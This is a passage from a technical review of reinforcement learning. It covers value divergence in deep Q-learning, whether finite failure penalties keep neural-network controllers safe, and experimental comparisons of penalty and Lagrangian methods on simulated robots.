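Small errors can also add up over long tasks, even when the data cover everything. Without discounting, the value error in a state is the sum of all later Bellman errors, so an error of 0.01 in the same direction at each of 4,096 steps adds up to about 41. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this on a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states, where the correct action leads one state forward and the wrong one leads back to the start. It compared a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, that bootstrapped after every step with one that bootstrapped only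 after 64 steps. Both had similar Bellman errors on their own targets, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the goal.

### How often values diverge in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any larger estimate soft divergence.

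Soft divergence occurred in 61 per cent of the runs with ordinary Q-learning, and some estimates rose above a million. But no estimate grew without limit, and many returned to plausible levels. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding a second adjustable weight, u, to the example with estimates w and 2w, which changed the estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values first grew rapidly and then converged to 0. This suggests that a flexible network can sometimes recover from growth that would continue with a single weight, but the simple example doesn't prove that Atari networks recover for the same reason.

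Unrealistic values usually coincided with low scores, but Q-learning sometimes played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

These runs date from 2018 and were short by the standards of the time. More recent studies examine particular causes of instability and do not give a comparable overall rate. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts when an action earns a reward. Raising the estimate for that action also raises its estimate in the next state, because the network generalizes across similar states. The same action then tends to have the highest estimate in the next state, which raises the original target again.

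This loop resembles the example with w and 2w, except that the two estimates rise by about the same amount, so each round multiplies the existing estimate by γ instead of 2γ. The estimate therefore stops growing at r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, even if the reward occurs only once and the true value is 1. The Atari estimates above 100 must therefore have another source of growth, such as a next state whose estimate rises faster than the one being updated.

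As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the next action with the highest estimated value matched the action just taken in the Atari game *Alien*. The count stayed high throughout training, which fits their explanation but is not conclusive, since repeating an action from one frame to the next is often the right choice.

### What reduces divergence

Bootstrapping less often had one of the largest effects in the Atari study. With ordinary Q-learning, soft divergence fell from 94 per cent of runs with one-step targets to 21 per cent with ten-step targets. The example with w and 2w shows why. If the target for state 1 uses n steps, each round multiplies w by 1.8 × 0.81ⁿ⁻¹, because of the extra discounting and the chance that the system has ended. The factor is 1.46 for two steps, 1.18 for three and 0.96 for four, so the estimates converge when n is at least four. *Analysis of Off-Policy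 n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) finds that a large enough n mitigates the deadly triad for linear value functions more generally.

Longer targets have a drawback when the data come from another controller, because they include rewards from actions that the current controller might not take. Methods that correct for this can become unstable themselves. *MINT* (2026) proposes such a correction and reports no unstable runs out of five in a deterministic navigation task. However, its learned value functions became unstable late in training when the dynamics were random and the controllers differed greatly.

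DQN usually reduces instability in another way, by calculating targets from a target network, a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. In the Atari study, soft divergence occurred in about 10 per cent of runs that combined a target network with the correction for overestimation, compared with 33 per cent of runs that used the correction alone. In the example with w and 2w, a target network slows divergence but does not prevent it, because the copy eventually receives the larger weight.

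A more recent remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network for each input. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) attributes divergence to self-excitation, in which raising one estimate raises its own target even more. This can happen in an ordinary network because a change at one input may affect distant inputs more than nearby ones. Layer normalisation limits the effect on distant inputs, and Q-learning remained stable with it in the paper's tests. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) adds to the theory and uses layer normalisation to run Q-learning without a target network or a large store of old data.

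Not every form of normalisation reliably stabilises training. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics from a group of inputs, causes divergence in some configurations and speeds up learning in others.

The entropy bonus from the previous section makes a controller try a wider range of actions, including some that the stored data hardly cover. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can amplify errors in the value function and destabilise learning. It used layer normalisation in one algorithm and extra data from a learned model of the system in another.

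Evidence on network size is mixed. In the Atari study, soft divergence under Q-learning rose from 53 per cent of runs with small networks to 67 per cent with larger ones, although the larger networks played better. By contrast, *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) found that larger value networks, with layers of 256 units instead of 64, made results more consistent across ten runs at every learning rate tested. The studies used different algorithms and measured different things, so neither establishes how network size affects the value error.

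For long tasks, network size seems to matter less than the number of updates that errors must pass through. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* trained standard methods on simulated manipulation and navigation tasks with datasets of up to a billion steps. Making a network 35 times larger, with 591 million weights, improved results on some tasks but was not enough to master them. With the original network, bootstrapping over several steps improved results on many tasks. No method achieved a perfect success rate on all four tasks, and the paper concludes that looking further ahead reduces error accumulation but does not eliminate it.

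## Does a finite penalty still guarantee safety and optimality with neural networks?

Massiani and colleagues left this question open. Besides the failure of the Bellman identity, they named a second obstacle. The values of viable and unviable states are no longer independent, so a penalty meant to lower the value of unviable states can also change the estimates inside the kernel.

No published theorem seems to settle this question in general. Whether a finite penalty is enough depends on which controllers the network can express, and for some families no penalty is large enough. A simple ratio distinguishes the two cases. The ratio, the examples that test it and the error bounds for value networks below are original derivations, not published results, and are short enough to check by hand.

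### Return gained per unit of risk

Suppose we have a family of controllers, such as all those a given network can express, and a distribution of starting states inside the kernel. For a controller u in the family, let J(u) be its average return and ρ(u) its average discounted risk. A controller is safe if it never fails from these starting states. Suppose the family contains at least one safe controller, and let J_safe be the best average return of any safe controller in it.

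Safe controllers never pay the penalty, while an unsafe controller u has a penalised return of J(u) − pρ(u). So u is worse than the best safe controller exactly when

p > (J(u) − J_safe) / ρ(u)

The right-hand side is the return that u gains over the best safe controller per unit of discounted risk. The penalty threshold is the least upper bound of this ratio over all unsafe controllers in the family. If the penalty is above this threshold, every optimal controller is safe and has the best return of any safe controller in the family. Some unsafe controller has a higher penalized return than every safe one if the penalty is below it. If the ratio has no upper bound, no finite penalty works.

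This test doesn't use the Bellman identity, and it allows random actions. In the earlier two-action example with no risk allowed, the ratio is 10 whatever the probability of the risky action. This matches the threshold found there, even though unsafe controllers can have a risk arbitrarily close to zero.

The ratio is certainly bounded if small risks do not occur. If every unsafe controller in the family has a risk of at least δ, and J_max is the best return in the family without a penalty, then any penalty above

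(J_max − J_safe) / δ

is enough. Such a δ always exists when there are finitely many states and both the dynamics and the controllers are deterministic. A network that picks the highest-scoring of several actions has infinitely many possible weights, but on a finite set of states it can produce only finitely many different controllers, and one of the unsafe ones has the smallest risk.

We can also bound δ from below. Let n be the number of states outside the failure set. The earlier argument about loops applies to any deterministic controller, so one that fails must do so within n steps. If the least likely starting state has probability m, then δ is at least mγⁿ.

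The penalty threshold in the exact theory depends much less on time, growing only with T_f. The proof compares the failing controller with a safe one that acts identically until the last viable state, so time spent inside the kernel does not affect the comparison. A limited family of controllers may not contain such a safe controller. The comparison then starts at the beginning of the trajectory, and discounting shrinks the penalty over the trajectory's full length.

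Consider a row of n states with a cliff after the last one. In each state the system can stay or move one place forward. The first move gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. An unrestricted controller can move once and then stay, which gives a return of 1 without risk, so any positive penalty is enough to make the optimal controller safe. Now suppose the controller must take the same action in every state. Always staying gives a return of 0. Always moving collects the reward of 1 but goes over the cliff after n steps, so with penalty p and discount factor γ its return is 1 − pγⁿ. The penalty must therefore exceed 1/γⁿ for staying to be better. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is 2.9 for 10 states, 194 for 50 and about 37,600 for 100.

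For a limited family of controllers, "optimal" means the best safe controller in that family. In the example, solving the penalised problem with a penalty above the threshold gives this controller, which earns 0. The unrestricted solution earns 1, and no penalty can close that gap because no safe controller in the family earns more than 0.

### A system for which no penalty is enough

With continuous states or weights, a family can contain unsafe controllers with arbitrarily small risk. The ratio may then be unbounded even if the system meets every assumption of the exact theorem.

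Suppose a position x starts at 0 and moves at a speed u that the controller chooses between 0 and 1. The reward rate equals the speed. The system can still stop at x = 1, but past that point it slides at speed 1, earns no further reward, and fails at x = 2. Let τ = 1. The kernel is the segment from 0 to 1, and T_f is 1 because every slide takes at most one time unit.

If the controller can choose its speed freely at each position, the best plan is to move at full speed and stop at x = 1. This earns 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632, the most any controller can earn, because all the reward comes from covering the segment and earlier reward is worth more. A controller that slides off earns no more and incurs the penalty, so any positive penalty is enough. The threshold formula also gives p* = 0, because the reward rate during the slide and the worst value inside the kernel are both 0.

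Now let the controller have a single adjustable number, a constant speed θ. The only safe choice is θ = 0, which earns nothing. Any other choice reaches the end of the segment at time 1/θ and fails one time unit later, so its penalised return is

θ(1 − e^(−1/θ)) − p e^(−1 − 1/θ)

For small θ, the return is almost exactly θ, but the discounted risk contains the factor e^(−1/θ), which shrinks far faster. The return gained per unit of risk is

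e θ (e^(1/θ) − 1)

which grows without limit as θ approaches 0. Whatever the penalty, some slow controller therefore beats standing still. The table gives the best speed for several penalties.

| Penalty | Best speed | Time of failure | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.130 | 8.7 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 14.4 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 19.7 | 0.051 |

Each hundredfold increase in the penalty beyond 100 delays failure by between five and six time units but never prevents it. The optimal speed approaches the safe value of 0 as the penalty grows but doesn't reach it at any finite penalty.

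This happens because one parameter sets the speed everywhere. Changing a failing controller's speed only at x = 1 would make it safe, but no controller in the constant-speed family can do this. A constant-speed controller can reduce risk only by moving more slowly along the whole segment, which also reduces its reward. Moving slowly is still better than stopping, because a long delay makes the discounted penalty negligible while most of the reward arrives early enough to count.

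Rounding θ makes the threshold finite again, but not useful. If θ must be a multiple of 0.1, the ratio is largest at θ = 0.1 and any penalty above 5,987 is enough. If θ must be a multiple of 0.01, the threshold rises to about 7 × 10⁴¹.

### How sharply the controller can change

No designer would use a network with one output for every state, so it is worth asking whether a more flexible family escapes the problem. Suppose that the controller slows down as it approaches the end of the segment:

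u(x) = k(1 − x) + c, cut off below at 0 and above at 1

The slope k is fixed, and training adjusts only c. A small network can represent this function exactly. With c = 0, the system approaches x = 1 more and more slowly but never reaches it, so it never fails. With a positive c, it reaches x = 1 at speed c and slides off the end.

For small c, slowing down to that speed takes a time of about (1/k) ln(1/c), apart from a constant. The discounted risk is therefore roughly proportional to c^(1/k), while the extra return is proportional to c. Their ratio behaves like

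c^(1 − 1/k)

If k is below 1, the exponent is negative and the ratio grows without limit as c shrinks, so no finite penalty works. If k is at least 1, the ratio stays bounded and some finite penalty works. For a general planning horizon τ, the threshold is k = 1/τ, so the controller's slope must be at least as large as the discount rate for a finite penalty to work. The drifting system discussed earlier had a similar threshold, but it came from the system's dynamics.

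With k = 0.5 and a penalty of 100, the best controller still crosses the end at a speed of about 0.002 and fails near time 12. With k = 2, any penalty above 0.28 gives the safe controller with c = 0, which earns 0.596, close to the 0.632 an unrestricted controller earns. If training can also adjust the slope, it is enough for the family to include some slopes above 1. The best safe controller then uses the steepest slope available, and shallower controllers with little risk earn too little to outperform it.

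This makes the constant-speed result less worrying for large networks, which can usually change their output quickly from one state to the next. But designers often limit how fast the output changes, for instance to avoid jerky motion. In this system, whether any penalty can work depends on that limit. A designer who sees a trained controller fail late and rarely might raise the penalty when they need to change the slope instead.

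### When a network represents the value function

Many methods use a network to estimate values and then choose the action that looks best. They can choose the action in each state separately, so the missing safe copy is no longer the difficulty. The difficulty now is that errors in the estimates could make leaving the kernel look better than staying in it.

Approximation errors can make the program choose an unsafe action however large the penalty is. In the version of the three-state example where going from A to B earns a reward of 10, any penalty above 44 makes staying in A optimal if the values are exact. Suppose instead that a network gives A and B the same estimate, v. Staying then scores 1 + 0.5v and going scores 10 + 0.5v, so the program always leaves A. If training fits v to the average of the two exact values, v is 4 − 0.25p for any penalty p above 44. Raising the penalty lowers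 the estimates for the viable state A and the unviable state B equally, so going still scores 9 more than staying.

A more accurate network can be safe, and the discrete zeroth-order condition shows how accurate it must be. Let W be an estimate of Vₚ that is wrong by at most ε in any state. The program knows the dynamics and the rewards, and in each state it takes the action with the highest r(x, a) + γW(next state). In a viable state, some action that stays in the kernel scores at least

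R_in + γ (inf V − ε)

while an action that leaves scores at most

R_out + γ (sup Vₚ + ε)

The program therefore never leaves the kernel if

(R_in + γ inf V) − (R_out + γ sup Vₚ) > 2γε

The left-hand side is the gap between the two sides of the zeroth-order condition. This gap only has to be positive when the values are exact, but it must exceed 2γε when they are estimated. In the original three-state example with p = 12, the gap is 2 if we count only the reward for actions that leave the kernel, so the program stays safe as long as the error is below 2. If the network estimates the value of each action directly, as in Q-learning, the error affects the whole score, so the gap must exceed 2ε.

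The same calculation limits the loss of return. Each action the program chooses is at most 2γε worse than the best one, so the total loss over a trajectory inside the kernel is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For an error of ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.3 when γ = 0.6 and about 20 when γ = 0.99. A network that is accurate enough for safety can therefore still perform poorly on the task.

### Why the uniform error test usually fails

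In a system with continuous states, the zeroth-order condition normally makes the value function jump at the kernel's boundary. Standard neural networks are continuous, so they cannot reproduce this jump. If the exact value drops by D at some point on the boundary, the network's estimate there must be wrong by at least D/2 on at least one side.

For the robot on the shelf with p = 10, the value drops by 2.06 at the edge. Any continuous estimate is therefore off by at least 1.03 somewhere near the edge, regardless of network size or training time.

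This is enough to make the test above fail. Everywhere on the boundary, the drop D is at least inf V − sup Vₚ. Since ε is at least D/2, the required margin 2γε is at least γ(inf V − sup Vₚ). The available gap is γ(inf V − sup Vₚ) + R_in − R_out, so it is large enough only if every action that stays in the kernel earns a higher reward than every action that leaves it, which is true of few reward functions. A larger penalty does not help, because it increases both the gap and the unavoidable error.

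A large error at the boundary can still be confined to a narrow band of states. If the estimate can change by at most Λ per unit of distance, the band in which it is wrong by more than ε has a width of at least

(D − 2ε) / Λ

For the shelf robot with Λ = 50 and ε = 0.1, the band is 0.037 wide on a shelf of length 1. With a penalty of 100 instead of 10, the drop at the edge grows to about 35 and the band to 0.70. Part of the band may lie beyond the edge, over the unviable states. So for a network with a limited slope, an unnecessarily large penalty spreads the error over more of the state space. This effect is absent from the exact theory, where a larger penalty doesn't change the values in the kernel.

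### A local condition that a network can meet

The program only compares the states it can reach in one step, so it can stay safe without accurate values everywhere. Let S be a set of states that contains all the starting states and none of the failure states. Suppose that in every state of S, the network gives some action that stays in S a higher score than every action that leaves S. Then, by induction, the program stays in S forever and never reaches a failure state.

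This condition depends only on the network's estimates, so it can hold even if they are far from the true values. Overestimating the values of states in S may reduce the return, but it does not endanger the system, and underestimating the values of states outside S does not endanger it either. The harmful errors are underestimating states in S and overestimating states outside S, and they matter only for states that the system could reach in one step from S.

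Such a set can leave out the states near the boundary, where some error is unavoidable. The estimate can start to fall while the state is still viable and be low before the state becomes unviable. S then consists of the states further inside the viability kernel. This is easy on the shelf, because the robot can stop anywhere. If the estimates fall between positions 0.04 and 0, the robot stays to the right of 0.04 and loses almost nothing.

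Retreating from the boundary like this is not always possible because, as with the satellite, the system may be unable to stay inside a given part of the kernel. Suppose a network gives low values to all states in which the braking car is less than 5 m from the wall. A car that is 6 m away at 7 m/s is viable, since it needs 4.9 m to stop, but even full braking leaves it 1.1 m from the wall, inside the low-value region. A set that leaves a margin of 2 m beyond the stopping distance works, because a car that brakes fully keeps this margin until it stops. The shape of the error near the boundary therefore matters as well as its size, and neither can be inferred from an average error measured during training.

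The penalty directly affects only the training target. A penalty above the exact threshold makes it easier for a network to meet the local condition, since the target then separates viable states from unviable ones. But a designer can't infer from the size of the penalty that the trained network meets the condition, and has to check it on the network itself.

### Lagrange multipliers as penalty thresholds

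Several papers on constrained reinforcement learning state that a finite penalty is exact for trained networks, usually with a threshold tied to a Lagrange multiplier. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the constrained and penalised problems have the same solutions if the penalty factor is at least as large as the largest multiplier at the constrained optimum. The proof assumes that this optimum satisfies the usual first-order conditions and that it also globally optimises the Lagrangian. The second assumption follows from the first in convex problems, but not necessarily in problems with neural networks.

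The difference matters because a multiplier measures only the gain per unit from a very small violation, while the penalty has to outweigh the gain from every violation. In an example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ d. With d = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the objective is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577. Suppose we add a penalty of κ times the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5. With κ = 1, which is well above the multiplier, the penalised objective at x = π/2 is 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is lower than 0.866, so minimising the penalised objective violates the constraint. The penalty is exact only if κ is above 1.73, the largest gain per unit of violation.

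Ramirez and colleagues use the example to criticise another common practice, adding the constraint function itself to the cost with a fixed weight, whether or not it exceeds the limit. With a weight below 1 the solution jumps to π/2, which breaks the constraint, and with a weight above 1 it jumps to 0, which satisfies the constraint at a needlessly high cost. No weight gives π/6. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations. When the allowed risk is zero, the two approaches are the same, because discounted risk is never negative and any risk is a violation. In their example with d = 0, the constrained solution is x = 0, and every weight above 1 gives it.

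A different difficulty arises at zero risk, where a finite multiplier may not exist. In the constant-speed family, increasing θ from 0 initially raises the return at a rate of 1 and the discounted risk at a rate of 0, since every derivative of e^(−1/θ) vanishes at 0. No finite penalty on risk can therefore offset the gain in return near θ = 0, and a theorem that assumes a finite multiplier at the constrained optimum does not apply to this family.

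*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) applies a finite penalty factor in each state separately, assuming that an optimal controller and optimal multipliers exist. The paper notes a related problem in practice: the multiplier may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states. The penalised controller is then only a suboptimal starting point, which a second stage has to improve.

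Other methods vary the penalty. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) increase it as the controller approaches the limit, because training is often unstable there. They prove a worst-case bound on how far the result can be from optimal, which is weaker than exactness but more realistic for a trained network.

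### The duality gap for parameterised controllers

Another approach is to measure how much a network loses compared with unrestricted controllers, for which strong duality holds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* does this for families of controllers it calls ε-universal. For any controller, such a family contains one whose action probabilities differ from the original's by at most ε in total in every state. The paper shows that discounting limits how much these differences build up over an infinite trajectory, keeping the total difference in the time spent in each state and action to at most ε/(1 − γ).

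The optimal value D of the dual problem for the family then satisfies

P ≥ D ≥ P − (B₀ + λB) ε/(1 − γ)

P is the best return of an unrestricted controller that respects the limit, and B₀ and B are the largest sizes of the reward and the cost. The multiplier λ comes from a version of the problem with the limit lowered by Bε/(1 − γ) to leave room for the approximation. The theorem also assumes that some controller stays strictly within the original limit.

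In the two-action example with an allowed risk of 0.01, P is 0.01 and B₀, B and λ are all 1. For ε = 0.001, the bound puts D between 0.0078 and 0.01, but for ε = 0.005 the lower end is negative. Above ε = 0.009, the stricter limit falls below zero, so no controller can meet it. With γ = 0.99 and the same limit and cost, ε would have to be below 0.0001 to keep the stricter limit above zero.

If the allowed risk is zero, the stricter limit is negative for every positive ε, so no controller can meet it. According to the paper, the multiplier is then infinite and the lower bound is uninformative. The theorem therefore covers networks with a positive risk limit but gives no information about the problem that Massiani and colleagues posed. Even with a positive limit, it bounds the value of the dual problem, not the risk of a particular controller. Strong duality allows a tie between safe and unsafe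 controllers when controllers are unrestricted, and the same tie can occur here.

The paper discusses another limitation of networks for continuous actions, which typically output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution with a fixed shape. This family of distributions isn't universal, because it cannot represent a controller that chooses between two very different actions.

A grid-world experiment in the paper shows the effect of a coarse family. A robot had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. When the program found the exact best path for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. Grouping neighbouring cells, so that the robot had to act the same way in every cell of a group, widened the gap. With the coarsest grouping, the robot could not learn a successful controller.

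### Convergence with a penalty on violations

The closest published result to a positive answer is a convergence theorem in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026). The controller explores as evenly as possible, subject to a constraint such as a limit on expected cost. The theorem covers problems with finite sets of states and actions in which the controller is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into a probability.

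Their argument uses the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a controller spends in each state and action. The problem is convex in the occupancy measure, even though it can have many poor local optima as a function of a network's weights. Wolf and colleagues assume that the weights and the occupancy measure determine each other locally, and that small changes in the occupancy measure require only small changes in the weights. They also assume that from any setting of the weights, the controller can move a little way towards the optimal occupancy measure. Under these assumptions, gradient steps on the weights make steady progress towards the global optimum.

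The constant-speed family is an example of what the last assumption excludes. To move towards the behaviour of the best unrestricted controller, a controller in this family would have to go faster along the segment and stop at the end, which it can't do with a single speed. The theorem would not apply to this example anyway, because its states are continuous.

Their main algorithm adds a penalty of β times the squared violation. This penalty is smooth, which suits gradient methods, but no finite β makes it exact if small violations give a first-order gain. A violation of size v can improve the objective by up to about νv, where ν is the multiplier, and adds a penalty of βv². A small enough violation therefore always gives a net gain, which is largest at v = ν/(2β). *CSPO* (2026) likewise notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to be exact, while only certain non-smooth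 penalties can be exact at a finite one.

Wolf and colleagues therefore aim for a controller that is within ε of the optimum and violates the constraint by at most ε, both on average over the randomness of training. The penalty that achieves this is

β = (ν + 1)(ν + √(ν² + 2)) / ε

With ν = 1 and ε = 0.01, β is about 546, and each tenfold improvement in accuracy needs a tenfold larger penalty. The guarantee applies to the last controller that training produces. Many earlier results cover only the average over all the controllers produced during training, so one controller's slack can offset another's violation. The number of trajectories needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, which is 10¹² for ε = 0.01 before constants. The researchers expect that a better analysis could reduce this number.

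An appendix replaces the square with the violation itself, as in the exact theory. Any fixed β of at least 2ν + 2 (4 when ν = 1) is then enough for every accuracy, provided that the weights and the occupancy measure determine each other over the whole family, the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and strong duality holds. This result covers general convex objectives and constraints, including an ordinary discounted return, but it assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled trajectories.

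Strong duality is enough for both results, even if no controller stays strictly within the limit. For linear constraints on a finite problem, strong duality holds whenever some controller satisfies the constraints. Discounted risk is linear in the occupancy measure, so both results could in principle apply to a limit of zero risk, which the duality-gap bound excluded.

Softmax controllers, like the controllers trained with an entropy bonus, never rule out an action completely, so their risk is not exactly zero if any action leaves the kernel from a state that the system visits. Wolf and colleagues show that a softmax controller can imitate any other to within ε if its scores may reach about ln(2n/ε), where n is the number of actions. For four actions and ε = 0.01, that is 6.7. Such a controller has very little risk, but it still falls short of the safety that a finite penalty guarantees in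 the exact theory.

The paper verifies its assumptions about the weights only for a table with a separate set of scores for every state, and only if the system can start in every state. If those states include unviable ones, some risk is unavoidable, so the limit cannot be zero. The assumptions remain unverified for deep networks, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments with continuous states go beyond the theorem.

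## How do penalties perform in deep reinforcement learning experiments?

No general theorem covers penalties in trained networks, so the evidence comes from experiments, nearly all with simulated robots. In these experiments, penalties usually reduce failures sharply but rarely eliminate them. The outcome depends on the size of the penalty, how the program explores, and the random seed, which fixes the chance events in a training run.

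The experiments also use different definitions of safety. In some, the first failure ends the episode and the controller should never fail, as in the exact theory. In others, the controller only has to keep its average cost per episode below a limit, often 25, which permits some unsafe steps.

### Safety Gym and the Minmax penalty

Comparing methods became easier in 2019, when OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must complete tasks while avoiding hazards. It has 18 main environments and nine more for debugging, according to Packt Hub. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate the problem. They tested ordinary algorithms, versions with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO approximates the reward and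 cost near the current controller, then takes the best small step that appears to respect the cost limit. *CSPO* cites the benchmark as evidence that simpler multiplier methods can match or beat approaches like CPO.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed one Safety Gym task to resemble the exact theory more closely. A small robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. Their program applied the learned Minmax penalty to collisions and trained the controller with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the controller. They compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with a multiplier, and CPO, with ten runs of each.

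The three competing methods earned high returns in short episodes, many of which ended in a collision. The Minmax version failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal, but its return was lower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the difference in return to the reward for moving towards the goal, which the robot collects faster on a direct and risky route.

The two constrained methods used a cost limit of 0, the best value found. The cost is never below 0, so at that limit the multiplier can never fall. It is a penalty that starts small and grows with every failure. Its poor result may mean the penalty grew too slowly, since an episode that ends at the first collision adds little to the measured cost.

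In a smaller experiment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a table instead of a network, so approximation error did not affect the results. The controller crossed a grid past a pool of lava, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. They tried penalties from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs. As on the chain-walk, small penalties left the controller unsafe and large ones slowed learning.

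### Learning from imagined failures

A program normally has to fail before it can learn from a penalty. Thomas and colleagues reduced the number of real failures by training several networks to predict the robot's next state. The program starts from states the robot has visited, simulates ten steps ahead, and penalises any failure it predicts. Simulated steps make up 90 per cent of the data used to train its value function and controller.

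The experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. Failure meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per robot, the method matched or beat the returns of four model-free methods, with far fewer failures during training.

Those competing algorithms could not predict failures with a model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. A better baseline is the same model-based algorithm without a penalty, which learned about as quickly but failed more often. Thomas and colleagues also tested several fixed penalties and found that larger ones led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning.

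The safety theorem evaluates each action by the worst prediction from a set that must contain the true next state. The tested algorithm instead averaged the networks' predictions, because using the worst one limited exploration too much. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the safety of the controllers in the experiments.

### Noise, temperature and a slower gait

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues trained controllers with both a failure penalty and an entropy bonus, then tested them. Their first system was a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tilts by 90 degrees. The reward encourages it to lean at 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor is too weak to recover.

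Every reward in this task is zero or negative, so without a penalty the controller could benefit from ending the episode early by failing. With angles in radians, standing upright earns a reward of about -0.49 per step, or -49 in total at the discount factor of 0.99. The penalty of 90 outweighs this total for any failure within about 60 steps.

The second system was a hopper with a penalty of 500, although the paper's list of settings gives 300. For each temperature, 25 controllers were trained per system, and each was tested in 100 episodes. During testing, the controllers always took their most likely action, with random noise added. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a failure. At the highest noise levels shown, the noise could be as large as the controller's strongest available action.

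| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 83 | 48 |

A higher temperature made both systems much more resistant to noise but lowered their return. The pendulum stayed closer to upright, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures, some hoppers stopped moving and collected only the reward for staying upright.

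The hopper's results without noise matter more for the theory. A large enough penalty should make the most likely action safe, but at a temperature of 1.0 the controllers still failed in 11 per cent of episodes. The success rate had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the 25 runs, so some controllers must have failed much more often than others. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues attribute the variation to poor solutions found during training. The failures do not contradict their theorem, which describes exact optima on finite sets of states. They also did not calculate whether a penalty of 500 is above the threshold for the hopper.

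### A direct test of safe value functions

Tseng (2021), in *Learning on Safe Value Functions*, set out to test the original theory of Massiani and colleagues with neural networks. In the first of two training stages, all task rewards were zero and the program learned only to avoid failure. In the second, it learned a task, starting from the first stage's networks and using their value estimates to block actions that looked unsafe. The penalty increased automatically as long as failures continued.

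The simpler system was a hovering craft that must not hit the ground. Over 50 runs, the program never failed in the second stage, while a program that learned the task from scratch with the same kind of penalty had a failure rate of 0.0008. The harder system was a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track. Over ten runs, the first stage reduced the failure rate during task learning from 0.70 to 0.031, a factor of about 22, although the paper's text gives 33.

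Both figures leave out failures in the first stage, when the program was still learning what was unsafe. When the program classified every available action as unsafe, it recorded an imaginary failure and reset the system instead of acting. On the cart, it found no safe action in 2.2 per cent of evaluation steps. A real machine cannot always escape by resetting, so the low failure rate partly reflects the test procedure. The 0.70 for learning from scratch shows that an adaptive penalty alone may give little protection during training.

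### Fixed penalties and adaptive multipliers

The broadest recent comparison is in *CSPO*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon. They ran 12 algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. Each run lasted ten million steps.

The table shows returns on five of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets. IPO uses a fixed-weight barrier that grows steeply near the cost limit. EPO uses a separate network to set the penalty. PPO-Lagrangian adapts a multiplier, and CSPO adds a further correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit.

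| Task | IPO | EPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Half-cheetah | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Car, buttons | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.14 (24.2) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| Point robot, goal | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

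IPO's average cost exceeded the limit in eight of the nine tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's in four, EPO's in one (by 0.2), and CSPO's in none. IPO is not representative of every fixed penalty, because its barrier works only if training starts from a controller within the limit. P3O, which penalizes any excess over the limit with a fixed weight of 20, did much better on the hopper. Its return was 1,255, about twice PPO-Lagrangian's, at a cost of 24.4.

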